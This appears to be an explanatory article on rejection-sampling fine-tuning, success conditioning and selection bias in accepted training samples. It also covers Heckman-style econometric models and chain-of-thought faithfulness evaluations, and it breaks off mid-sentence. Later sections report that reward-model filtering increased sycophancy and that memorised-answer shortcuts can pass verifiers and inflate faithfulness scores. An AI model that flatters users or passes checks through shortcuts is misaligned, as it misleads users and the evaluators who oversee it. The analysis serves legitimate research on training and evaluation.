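# Selection bias when models learn only from successful, search-found solutions

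## How models are trained on solutions that passed a check

A language model can produce part of its own training data. Developers give it problems whose answers a computer can check, let it attempt each problem several times, discard the attempts that fail the check, and train the model to imitate the rest. This is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test, so that the remaining draws follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Here the easy distribution is the model's ordinary output and the hard one is good solutions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the method as among the most widely used and least documented for refining models after their initial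 training.

Models are trained on model-written solutions that passed a check mainly because human-written solutions are expensive, while a model can write thousands overnight and a checker costs little to run. The model's own solutions can also be better training material. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) took about 5,000 competition mathematics questions and fine-tuned a model on either one human-written solution per question or one correct solution per question that the model had written itself. The model trained on its own solutions scored higher. The researchers guess that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write anyway.

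The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over what it writes or does next. After "seven times eight is", for example, it might put 95% on "56" and spread the rest over other continuations. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at a problem, with its reasoning steps, any tool calls and the final answer. Four lines of algebra ending in "x = 3" would be a trajectory. The *verifier* is the program, test suite, proof checker or model that accepts or rejects a trajectory. For the algebra problem, it could be a script that compares the last number with 3. The *accepted set* consists of the trajectories that pass and go into training.

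### One training round

Singh and colleagues began with 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had the model write 32 solutions to each, or 240,000 in total. They sampled with some randomness so that the solutions to a problem would differ. For APPS, a set of programming exercises, they used 2,342 problems and sampled 64 solutions to each.

The verifier then checked each trajectory, comparing the final answer with the reference answer for mathematics and running test cases for programs. It assigned each trajectory a single bit, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.

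Easy problems are heavily overrepresented among the accepted solutions. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in 90% of its attempts and a hard one in 5%. Thirty-two attempts at each yield about 29 accepted solutions to the easy problem and one or two to the hard one. Before training, Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most ten solutions per problem. In this example, the cap reduces the imbalance from about 18:1 to about 6:1.

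The rule for choosing among candidates affects which prompts are represented in the training set, even when every candidate has a decent score. Lambert gives an example in which a model grades four completions for each of five prompts. Taking the best completion for each prompt gives one training example per prompt, while taking the five highest-graded completions overall gives two from one prompt and none from another.

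The developers then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights to make the accepted solution to each problem more probable, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Singh and colleagues maximise the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where x is the problem, y the solution, p the model's probability for that solution and r the verifier's score. Because r is 0 for every rejected solution, failures add nothing to the objective. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, groups this with several other techniques under the name success conditioning, which means acting as the old policy acted in the cases where it went on to succeed.

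Finally, the improved model samples a new batch of solutions and the process repeats. Singh and colleagues restarted fine-tuning from the original base model each round to limit how far the model drifted from its general abilities. Repetition helped on MATH, where three rounds brought a large model to 41.9% on test problems, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made test results worse, which Singh and colleagues attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems.

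### Pass@k and calibration

Accuracy on a single attempt is the obvious way to score the result, but it misses two properties that filtering can alter.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem that the model solves one time in ten has a Pass@1 of 10% and a Pass@10 of about 65%. Benchmarks report the average over problems. In a training loop with a perfect verifier and 32 attempts per problem, the average Pass@32 over the training problems is the expected share of them that contribute at least one solution to the accepted set. Singh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model beat the base model at every k they tried, usually by the widest margin at k = 1.

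*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. A model can become more accurate but less well calibrated if its confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

### History: from board games to language models

The loop of searching for good solutions, imitating them and searching again predates its use in language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named it expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite edges. Their "expert" was a tree search, which simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and favoured the moves that led to wins. Their "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to predict the search's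 choice without running the search. The network's predictions then steered the search towards promising moves, and the stronger search supplied new examples to imitate. The guided search won 97% of its games against the same search without the network. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave the unguided search a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues also compared two targets for the apprentice to copy. One network learned only the move that the search picked, while another learned the share of simulations that each move received. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second played about 50 Elo points stronger (Elo is the rating scale used in chess), apparently because it had learned how close the alternatives were.

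AlphaZero, the program presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), ran a similar cycle from randomly initialised parameters and outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the cycles are similar because AlphaZero's tree search finds improvements to the current policy, and its network learns to predict the search's moves and the outcomes of its games.

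In language model training, a verifier took over much of the role of tree search. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning. The model wrote a chain of reasoning for each question, and they kept the chains that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. They explicitly assumed that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not. Progress stalled because problems the model never solved provided no training signal, so they showed the model the answer as a hint.

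Singh and colleagues developed ReST-EM, which dropped STaR's hints and sampled many attempts per problem instead of only the model's most likely one. They also applied the loop to larger models and harder problems. On MATH, ReST-EM raised scores by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.3 for a larger one.

By 2025, rejection sampling had become one stage in a longer training sequence. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) first fine-tuned a model on a few thousand example conversations and then applied reinforcement learning. It next used rejection sampling and fine-tuning on reasoning problems mixed with other material, such as writing tasks, followed by a second phase of reinforcement learning.

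### How reinforcement learning uses the rejected attempts

The reinforcement learning in that sequence relied, for mathematics and code, on the same kind of verifier. This is RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the verdict on each fresh attempt is the reward. The algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each question the model writes a group of 16 attempts, and each attempt i with reward r_i receives a score, its advantage:

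A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with reward 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would instead discard the 12 wrong attempts.

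Subtracting the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward lets the algorithm learn directly from failed attempts. Zelikman and colleagues point out that without this subtraction, the gradient of expected success with a reward of 1 or 0 has no term for failures. They present STaR as an approximation to that gradient. Failures still become less likely, because probabilities must sum to one, but nothing in the training data identifies them.

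RLVR keeps sampling from the policy as it changes during training, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning collects a whole dataset from one fixed policy before any update. Singh and colleagues value the second approach because it takes less compute and is easier to run with very large models.

RLVR still selects, but at a different point. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. A problem that the model always solves therefore adds nothing to RLVR training, while in ReST-EM it would contribute the maximum of ten solutions. A problem that the model never solves adds nothing under either method.

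### Stacked filters in two recipes from 2026

Working pipelines have filters besides the verifier, which is usually the only one mentioned in descriptions of the loop. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer weather questions by writing code that queries atmospheric data. A trajectory entered the accepted set only if it earned full credit from the verifier, the server had recorded a call to the tool that the question required, and the final answer was in a valid format. For most numerical questions, full credit meant an answer within 1% of the reference value. The smaller model combined full credit with the required tool call in 31.7% of its attempts, and the larger model did so in 55.0%.

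Yu and colleagues then ranked the eligible trajectories for each question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then those with fewer turns, then the shorter ones, and kept at most two. In one trajectory they print from a later stage of training, the model writes a script that crashes on an indexing mistake, reads the error message, fixes the script and answers correctly. The eligibility rules explicitly allow such repairs. But when a question has at least two eligible error-free solutions, the ranking drops the repaired one, so the model does not train on the repair.

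Yu and colleagues compared this filtered fine-tuning with RLVR on 125 held-out questions. The scores are average verifier credit, from 0 to 1.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.394 | 0.648 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| RLVR | 0.572 | 0.687 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLVR | 0.521 | 0.708 |

Filtering improved scores at both model sizes, and RLVR alone improved them more. Fine-tuning before RLVR was associated with a lower final score for the small model and a higher one for the large model, so it is less clear whether fine-tuning is good preparation for RLVR. Each configuration was trained only once, and the best checkpoints were chosen using these same questions, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence.

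Tencent's robotics and vision teams used a different set of filters for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that reasons about images for robots. They sampled four trajectories per question from a version already trained with reinforcement learning. The answer had to pass the verifier, and a language model then rejected reasoning that was repetitive, incoherent or poorly grounded in the image. The teams also favoured questions on which the retained attempts agreed, because they thought agreement was more likely to reflect sound reasoning than a lucky guess. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on the roughly one million examples that remained. Favouring agreement probably also tilts the data toward questions that are already easy for the model, since its attempts tend to agree on those.

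### Where selection happens

Selection starts with the problems. Singh and colleagues' comparison used only the MATH training questions for which they had at least one correct solution from the model, about 5,000 of 7,500. The search also selects, because a solution that the policy almost never writes will rarely turn up in 32 attempts, however good it is. The verifier then determines which attempts pass, but it checks only part of each one. For example, a script that compares final answers will accept a derivation in which two mistakes cancel. Finally, rules such as caps, rankings and preferences for short answers determine which accepted trajectories are kept.

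In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a voice assistant by rejecting whole trajectories that failed verifiable tests, with a preference for brevity across all tasks. This preference eroded the assistant's ability to chain several tool calls together, which requires long trajectories.

This selection is deliberate. A model trained to imitate an unfiltered sample of its own output would, on average, stay the same, so the improvement comes from the filter. But filtering for correct answers also changes the mix of problems, solution styles and kinds of mistake in the training data, and the question is how those changes affect the model.

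## What imitating only successes does to a model's behaviour

Russo works out the policy that success conditioning targets and how much better it performs than the old policy. The results are exact but assume unlimited samples and a model that fits the target policy perfectly.

### The success-conditioned policy

Russo treats an attempt as a sequence of states and actions. In text generation, the state s is everything written so far and the action a is the next token. Let π₀(a|s) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in state s. The success-conditioned policy, π₊(a|s), is the probability that the old policy took a in s, given that the attempt went on to succeed. Bayes' rule gives

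π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

where V(s) is the old policy's chance of success from state s and Q(s,a) is its chance of success once it has taken action a there. An action that succeeds twice as often as the average action in that state becomes twice as probable. Put another way, the new probability of an action is its share of the successes.

Russo's smallest example is a two-armed bandit, which is a single choice between two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 pays out with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The old policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.5. Of its successes, 49.5% came from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2, so the success-conditioned policy pulls the arms in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.50005. Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so one round of conditioning closes 1% of the gap between the old policy and the best one.

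### How much one round improves the policy

The gain is small because the two arms succeed at almost the same rate, so a success is weak evidence of which arm was used. Russo measures this with action-influence, the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates. This is the standard deviation of Q(s,a) over the actions that the old policy draws, divided by the mean and then squared. In the bandit the standard deviation is 0.005 and the mean is 0.5, so action-influence is 0.01² = 0.0001.

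The main theorem is that three quantities are equal at every state:

relative advantage = chi-squared policy change = action-influence

The relative advantage is the gain in success rate, as a fraction of V(s), from choosing one action by the new policy and then continuing with the old one. The chi-squared change is the squared relative change in action probability, averaged over actions drawn from the old policy. In the bandit, each arm's probability changes by 1% of its old value, so the chi-squared change is 0.0001. The success rate also rises by 0.0001 of its old value, from 0.5 to 0.50005.

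The proof uses the advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which averages zero under the old policy. By the formula for π₊, each action's probability changes by the fraction A/V. The average square of that fraction under the old policy is both the chi-squared change and, by definition, the action-influence. The average advantage under the new policy is the old average, zero, plus the old policy's average of A²/V. Dividing this by V gives the average of A²/V², which is the same number.

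A policy that has barely changed has therefore barely improved. Developers can check for this by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities along successful attempts they already have, without generating or grading anything new. Russo leaves open how well this diagnostic works in real training, where a model can also change for reasons unrelated to success.

Repeating the procedure helps, but slowly. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that repeated exact conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. For a single choice, each round multiplies an action's weight by its success rate. In the two-armed bandit, the policy would need 110 rounds to pull the better arm 90% of the time. Brun and Sun's worst-case bound on the number of rounds can be far larger for problems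 with many steps, though typical problems may need fewer rounds than the bound.

### Why success cannot fall, and why rare actions usually stay rare

Action-influence is a square, so it is never negative. From any state, choosing one action by the new policy and then returning to the old one is therefore at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same argument applies at the next state, so using the new policy for two steps is at least as good as using it for one, and so on to the end of the attempt. Exact conditioning therefore cannot lower the success rate, and can fail only by leaving the policy almost unchanged.

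Russo also shows that π₊ is the solution to a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods, such as the PPO algorithm, search for the largest estimated improvement within a limit on how far the policy may move. Developers usually choose that limit by hand, but in success conditioning the data determine it, because the permitted chi-squared change equals the action-influence along successful attempts.

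A chi-squared limit on policy change tightly restricts how much the probability of a rare action can rise. Suppose the old policy takes some action once in 10,000 attempts and the limit is 1. The action's probability can then rise to about 1%. With the same limit on KL divergence, a more common measure of the difference between two distributions, it could rise to about 16%.

That comparison holds the limit fixed, but in success conditioning the limit grows with action-influence. By the formula for π₊, if the old policy succeeds half the time from some state, no action there can more than double in probability, however good it is. An action that the policy takes 1% of the time and that always works would rise only to about 2%, because more common actions also succeed. But if the policy solves a problem in only 1% of attempts, and every success opens with the same unusual substitution, conditioning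 raises the probability of that substitution from 1% to 100%.

The guarantee compares the new policy with the policy that produced the attempts, on the task they were meant for. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied methods that break the link between an attempt and its intended task by relabelling each attempt with whatever goal it happened to reach. They showed that such training first averages the policies for all the goals, then reweights the average by success. The reweighting helps, but the averaging can do more harm than it repairs. In their two-task example, the trained policies earned about 13% less than the policies they started from. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids this problem because it pairs each solution with the question the model was trying to answer. Hints do weaken that link. In *Understanding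 Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) found that training on hinted attempts without a correction favours whichever successes the hints made more likely.

### The link to REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which samples attempts from the current model and adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. Russo proves that the first gradient step of imitating successes points in the same direction. The two steps differ only by a factor of 1/ρ, where ρ is the current success rate, and changing the step size can cancel that factor. Sampling fresh attempts after every step would make imitating successes identical to REINFORCE.

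Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead takes many steps on one batch. After the first step, the model has moved away from the policy that wrote the data, so the later steps no longer follow the gradient of its own success rate. They still head for π₊, the target that the batch defines. A short derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains why they remain useful. It starts from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u and applies it to the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each successful attempt. The result is a lower bound on the new success rate:

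new success rate ≥ ρ × (1 + reduction in imitation loss)

The imitation loss is the average negative log-probability a model gives to the old policy's successful attempts. Any reduction in this loss guarantees a higher success rate, even if the model never reaches π₊. The guarantee requires the loss to fall across all the successes the old policy could produce, but a training run measures it only on the successes in its sample.

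When a model trains on several problems, the weight given to each problem affects what training optimizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that plain REINFORCE optimizes the average success rate across problems. If developers instead average the accepted solutions within each problem and give every problem equal weight, training optimizes approximately the average logarithm of the success rate. This multiplies each problem's gradient by about one over its success rate, which is 20 for a problem solved 5% of the time and 1.1 for one solved 90% of the time. The two objectives have the same optimum when there is only one problem. Davis and Recht found no theoretical reason to prefer either objective.

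### Luck and skill

Some attempts succeed because of events that the policy does not control. Suppose an agent must fetch a figure from one of two unreliable web services. It calls service A 60% of the time, and A returns the data in half of those calls. It calls service B the other 40%, and B returns the data in a quarter of those calls. The agent succeeds whenever it gets the data, so its success rate is 40%. Three quarters of its successes came through A, so imitating only the successes raises the probability of calling A from 60% to 75% and the success rate from 40% to 43.75%.

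With the same numbers, suppose A and B are two ways of solving an equation, and success depends only on what the model writes after choosing one. The model then imitates the later choices as well as the first. The success-conditioned policy still picks A 75% of the time, but it continues only in ways that led to a correct answer, so it succeeds every time.

Russo describes the difference with two occupancy measures. One counts how often each state occurs in the old policy's successful attempts, and the other counts how often it occurs when the new policy runs. In the web example, the state "the service has returned the data" occurs in every successful attempt but in only 43.75% of the new policy's runs, because the agent can copy the choice of service but can't make the service return the data. In text generation, each token is added to the end of the existing text, so the transitions are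 deterministic and the two measures are equal.

If a verifier always gives the same text the same verdict, one round of exact conditioning on passing would produce a model that passes every time. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dymetman calls this ideal the filtered model. It gives failing outputs zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of passing ones, so a correct solution that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. Real gains are much smaller. ReST-EM, for example, added roughly six points on MATH. The test problems are new, so the accepted set holds no solutions to them, and real models also fit their targets imperfectly.

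Luck again affects outcomes when a language model works as an agent. Websites time out, people answer unpredictably, and a search engine may return different results for the same query. A test suite that randomly passes or fails the same program has a similar effect, even when the model only writes text. *Divergent Paths* (2026) treats each run of an agent as one draw from a random process, and notes that identical starting conditions can lead to both success and failure. Mixed outcomes alone do not show how much was luck, because the agent's own sampling also varies between runs.

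Russo's guarantee still holds under randomness, since the web agent improved, but randomness prevents conditioning on success from finding the best policy. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) proved that imitating the attempts that reached a chosen total reward recovers the best policy when the environment is deterministic, the chosen reward is the best achievable one, and the data include attempts that reached it. If the environment is slightly random, their bound on the shortfall from the best policy grows with the square of the number of steps.

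One of their counterexamples shows how the two results are compatible. A good action succeeds 90% of the time, but the old policy takes it in only 10% of attempts. A bad action succeeds 10% of the time, and the old policy takes it in 90% of attempts. Both actions produce the same number of successes, so the conditioned policy chooses each half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure because it is far below the achievable 90%. By Russo's standard it is a large improvement, because the old policy succeeded only 18% of the time.

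*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions. One always earns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The data contain each action equally often. Of the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third were lucky gambles. A policy that imitates these attempts gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, whereas always taking the safe action would earn 1. More data would not help, because the accepted set would still exclude the losing gambles.

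The remedy was to group attempts so that the groups carried no information about chance events, and then condition on each group's average reward instead of each attempt's own reward. On the gambling task, this method scored 1.0, compared with −0.02 for ordinary conditioning. On Connect Four, against an opponent that played partly at random, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80.

### When the criterion for success is a proxy

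Besides luck, the gambling example has a mismatch between the goal, which was a high average reward, and the filter, which kept attempts that earned exactly 1. Russo's guarantee applies to whatever the filter counts as success, which may differ from what the developers want.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a filter that matches the goal exactly: accept each attempt with a probability equal to its reward, so that an attempt worth 0.7 has a 70% chance of acceptance. The acceptance rate then equals the average reward, and the guarantee covers both. Practitioners more often use a threshold, keeping every attempt that scores above some value or the best few per cent. Russo compares such a proxy with the faithful filter at each state:

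gain from proxy / gain from faithful filter = √(proxy influence / true influence) × alignment

Both gains are advantages in the true reward. One action-influence is measured under the proxy and the other under the true reward. Alignment is the correlation, across actions, between their advantages under the proxy and under the true reward. A proxy can beat the faithful filter if it separates the actions more sharply and ranks them in much the same way. If the correlation is negative, the policy gets worse.

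Another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrates the formula. One action always earns 0.9, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.1. The old policy chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. The faithful filter would make it choose the first action 90% of the time, raising the average to 0.82. A filter that accepts only a reward of 1 keeps just the second action's successes, so the new policy always chooses that action and the average falls to 0.1. The proxy separates the actions 1.25 times as sharply as the true reward does, but alignment is −1, so the faithful filter's gain of 0.32 becomes a loss of 0.40.

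Thresholds can also help, as Russo's example with 100 arms shows. Ninety-nine moderate arms have an average reward of 0.5, with individual rewards clustered near 0 and 1. One special arm averages 0.9, and its rewards are nearly always close to that. The old policy pulls all the arms equally often, so it picks the special arm 1% of the time. The faithful filter raises this to only 1.8%. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to about 3%, because the special arm passes about 92% of the time and a typical moderate arm about 30%.

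A threshold of 0.98 reverses the ranking. The special arm's reward now exceeds it about 5% of the time, compared with about 9% for a typical moderate arm. The filter favours the most volatile arms, and the average reward falls below its starting level. Raising the threshold therefore improves the policy up to a point and then damages it. The accepted attempts don't show when that point has passed, because they all have excellent scores.

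For language models, a matching final answer is a proxy for a sound solution, as a passed test suite is for a correct program. The same formula applies here, although verifiers' errors have their own patterns and consequences.

### Limited samples and imperfect fitting

Russo's formulas use exact probabilities, but an accepted set is a finite sample. In the two-armed bandit, the better arm accounts for 50.5% of successes. In a sample of 1,000 successes, chance moves that share by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, three times the difference the policy is supposed to learn. More than a third of such samples would contain more successes from the worse arm, and imitating them would make the policy slightly worse. Over repeated rounds, these chance movements can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions.

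Long tasks can require far larger samples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic environment in which the advantage of the better first action appears only in attempts with a very high total reward. The data-collecting policy reaches such a reward with probability at most 10^(−H/2), where H is the number of steps. For a 20-step task, that is at most one attempt in ten billion. Dynamic programming estimates the value of individual steps and combines them, so it only needs each step to appear somewhere in the data. Conditioning on the final outcome generally cannot join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another.

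Fitting errors accumulate over long texts too. Russo bounds the difference in success rate between a trained model and π₊ by √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the excess imitation loss over a whole attempt and M is the largest ratio between the two occupancy measures, which is 1 for text. If a model has an excess loss of just 0.001 per token (in natural-log units) on solutions 1,000 tokens long, then Δ is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the model's success rate is within 71 percentage points of π₊'s. The actual gap may be much smaller.

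A given kind of model cannot match every target. Dymetman shows this with three-token sequences that pass if the first token equals the last. The base model passes about 35% of the time, and the filtered model would always pass. Dymetman then restricts the trained model to choosing each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the third. The closest such imitation of the passing sequences passes about 39% of the time. Large language models can use much more of the preceding text, but they have a related difficulty. To match the filtered model, they must estimate at every token how likely each continuation is to end in success. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, no standard model that generates text token by token can do this exactly.

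## What econometric selection models say about accepted samples

In the 1970s, several economists faced samples of this kind when they studied what determines the wages women can earn. Surveys recorded wages only for women with jobs. A woman takes a job when the wage offered exceeds the lowest wage she would accept, so women in the sample tended to have better offers than otherwise similar women outside it. James Heckman worked out the size of the resulting error and a way to correct it. He received half of the 2000 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences "for his development of theory and methods for analyzing selective samples".

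### Heckman's two equations

One equation describes who enters the sample, and the other describes the quantity of interest:

selection: person i works if w_i·γ + u_i > 0

outcome: y_i = x_i·β + ε_i, recorded only if person i works

Here y is the wage, x holds the recorded characteristics that affect it, such as education, and w holds those that affect the decision to work. The economist estimates the weights γ and β. The terms u and ε represent all the unrecorded factors, such as ambition, which might make a person both more likely to work and better paid. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ.

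If ρ is zero, the hidden factors that bring people into work have nothing to do with pay, and a regression on workers alone gives the right weights. Otherwise the average wage among workers with given characteristics is

E[y | x, w, works] = x·β + ρσ·λ(w·γ), where λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z)

The numerator φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which equals the person's probability of working. Their ratio λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of u among people who work. Someone whose recorded characteristics make work unlikely will work only if u is large enough to compensate. Since ε rises by ρσ on average for each unit of u, the bias, which is the average of ε among workers, is ρσλ.

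Suppose ρ is 0.6 and σ is 1. In a group where 20% of people work, λ is 1.40 and the bias is about 0.84. In a group where 80% work, λ is 0.35 and the bias is about 0.21. These unequal biases also distort comparisons between the groups. If the second group's true average wage offer is 1 unit higher than the first's, the difference among workers is only 1 + 0.21 − 0.84 = 0.37.

The model applies to an accepted set if "works" is replaced with "passes the verifier" and y measures how sound an attempt's reasoning is. With the same numbers, accepted solutions are 0.84 units sounder than the model's typical attempts on a problem it passes 20% of the time, but only 0.21 units sounder on one it passes 80% of the time. Anyone who judged a model by its accepted solutions would therefore overrate it, especially on hard problems. In the first round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning for their voice assistant,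 Li and Shi kept 221 of 1,320 attempts, or about 17%, which would give a bias of 0.90.

Economists treat ρσλ as an error to remove because they want the average wage offer in the whole population. A developer, however, wants the model to write more like its accepted solutions, so when y is soundness, ρσλ is the improvement from filtering.

Selection becomes a distortion when y is a trait that nobody meant to select for, such as length or flattery, or when ρ is negative. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to some problems and writes a derivation to fit each one. Memorisation would raise the chance of passing but might make the derivation less sound. Accepted solutions could then be less sound than the average attempt.

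### An identity that holds for any trait

Heckman's formula relies on normal distributions, and many traits of a solution are simply present or absent. A simpler identity covers those. Let A be 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the verifier accepts it. The share of accepted attempts with the trait is E[AC]/E[C]. Subtracting the share among all attempts, E[A], gives

share among accepted − share among all = (E[AC] − E[A]·E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

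Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, point out that this follows from algebra and requires no causal assumptions. It also holds for numerical traits such as length, with averages in place of shares.

We can check this identity with the agent that called web service A in 60% of its attempts. It succeeded in 40% of all attempts, and it both called A and succeeded in 30% of all attempts. The covariance between calling A and succeeding is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06. Dividing by the success rate, 0.40, gives 0.15, which is the rise from 60% to 75% after conditioning on success. Russo's formula for the success-conditioned policy is this identity with "took action a" as the trait.

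By the identity, filtering shifts every trait that covaries with passing, whether or not the verifier examines that trait, and fine-tuning can carry the shift into the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that used a reward model, a network trained to score answers, to choose samples for fine-tuning. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose in 18 of 20 runs, and the average change was 1.5 percentage points. A positive covariance between sycophancy and the reward model's score would produce this rise, though other effects of fine-tuning might contribute. The same procedure could reduce more brittle kinds of misalignment.

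### Difficulty as a common cause

A trait can be correlated with passing even if it has no effect on whether any attempt passes. Suppose a model makes equally many attempts at an easy problem and a hard one. On the easy problem, 90% of attempts pass and 80% are short. On the hard problem, 10% pass and 20% are short. Within each problem, short and long attempts pass at the same rate. Half of all attempts are short, but 90% of accepted attempts come from the easy problem, so 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of accepted attempts are short.

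Difficulty is a confounder here, a common cause of both length and passing. The law of total covariance separates its contribution from the rest:

Cov(A, C) = covariance between the groups' averages + average covariance within groups

In the example, the between-group term accounts for the whole 24-point gap. The filter changed the mix of problems but not the mix of lengths within each problem. Developers can undo this kind of shift by giving each problem equal weight, but that would not correct a shift within problems.

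### Two routes to a right answer

Filtering can also make two independent things correlated. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts and, independently, has a shortcut in 30% of them, perhaps a remembered answer. If either is enough to get the right answer and the model is wrong without them, it is right in 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% of attempts.

Shortcut use and sound reasoning are independent across all attempts, but negatively related among right answers. Every right answer without a shortcut must have come from sound reasoning, while only 40% of those with a shortcut involved any. Someone who saw only the accepted set would conclude that shortcuts drive out sound reasoning, although the model's behaviour contains no such connection. Statisticians call this collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from the two causes collide at the variable used for selection.

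Both routes also become more common in the accepted set. Sound reasoning rises from 40% to 69%, and shortcuts rise from 30% to 52%. The developers want more sound reasoning but probably don't want more shortcuts. An evaluator who scored only right answers would overstate the share of sound reasoning by 29 percentage points.

Scores based only on right answers can put models in the wrong order. Pan and Pan construct a case in which a model that relies on its written reasoning 45% of the time scores 50%, and a model that relies on it 70% of the time scores 31%. The case is extreme because sound reasoning must almost always fail unless a shortcut is also available. When they raised the success rate of reasoning without a shortcut from 0.1% to 10%, reversals nearly vanished from their grid of hypothetical models.

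### A measured gap in evaluations

Pan and Pan examined the protocols of 18 papers on faithfulness (whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer) and related questions. They found several selection rules, sometimes within the same paper. One paper searched for shortcuts only in correct answers to Putnam competition problems but used all the retained pairs of inputs in another analysis. A second kept cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and a third kept cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The 18 papers are a targeted selection, so they can't show how common correctness filtering is in the field.

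Their experiment used small arithmetic tasks in which each step builds on earlier results. A model solved the original task and, in a separate query, a version with one intermediate value changed. A program computed the correct answer to each version, and the model was counted as complying if it answered the changed version correctly.

GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original tasks and complied on 299 of those (58.1%). Across all 1,000 tasks, it complied on 507 (50.7%). The gap is 7.4 percentage points, which matches the identity: (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 = 0.074.

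Pan and Pan found positive gaps in the three other deployments that made mistakes on the original tasks: 6.0 points for deepseek-v4-flash, 2.4 for deepseek-v4-pro and 1.6 for GLM-5.2. Only the deepseek-v4-flash gap was statistically significant by itself, and only narrowly. Pooling all four deployments gave clear evidence of an association between correctness and compliance.

The share of the gap associated with difficulty depends on how difficulty is measured. When GLM-5.3's tasks were grouped by the number of operations open to editing, 42.8% of the gap lay between groups, though this does not show that difficulty caused that share. Grouping the same records by a different measure of difficulty put only 26.6% between groups. The number of operations is also an inconsistent guide to difficulty, since the model complied more often on tasks with eleven operations than on tasks with three.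 Reweighting the correct answers by operation count removed between 23% and 34% of the gap.

The main runs give no evidence of collider bias, because the detector found no shortcut use. It could have missed a model that quietly used a correct cue. Two small follow-up tests did elicit shortcuts:

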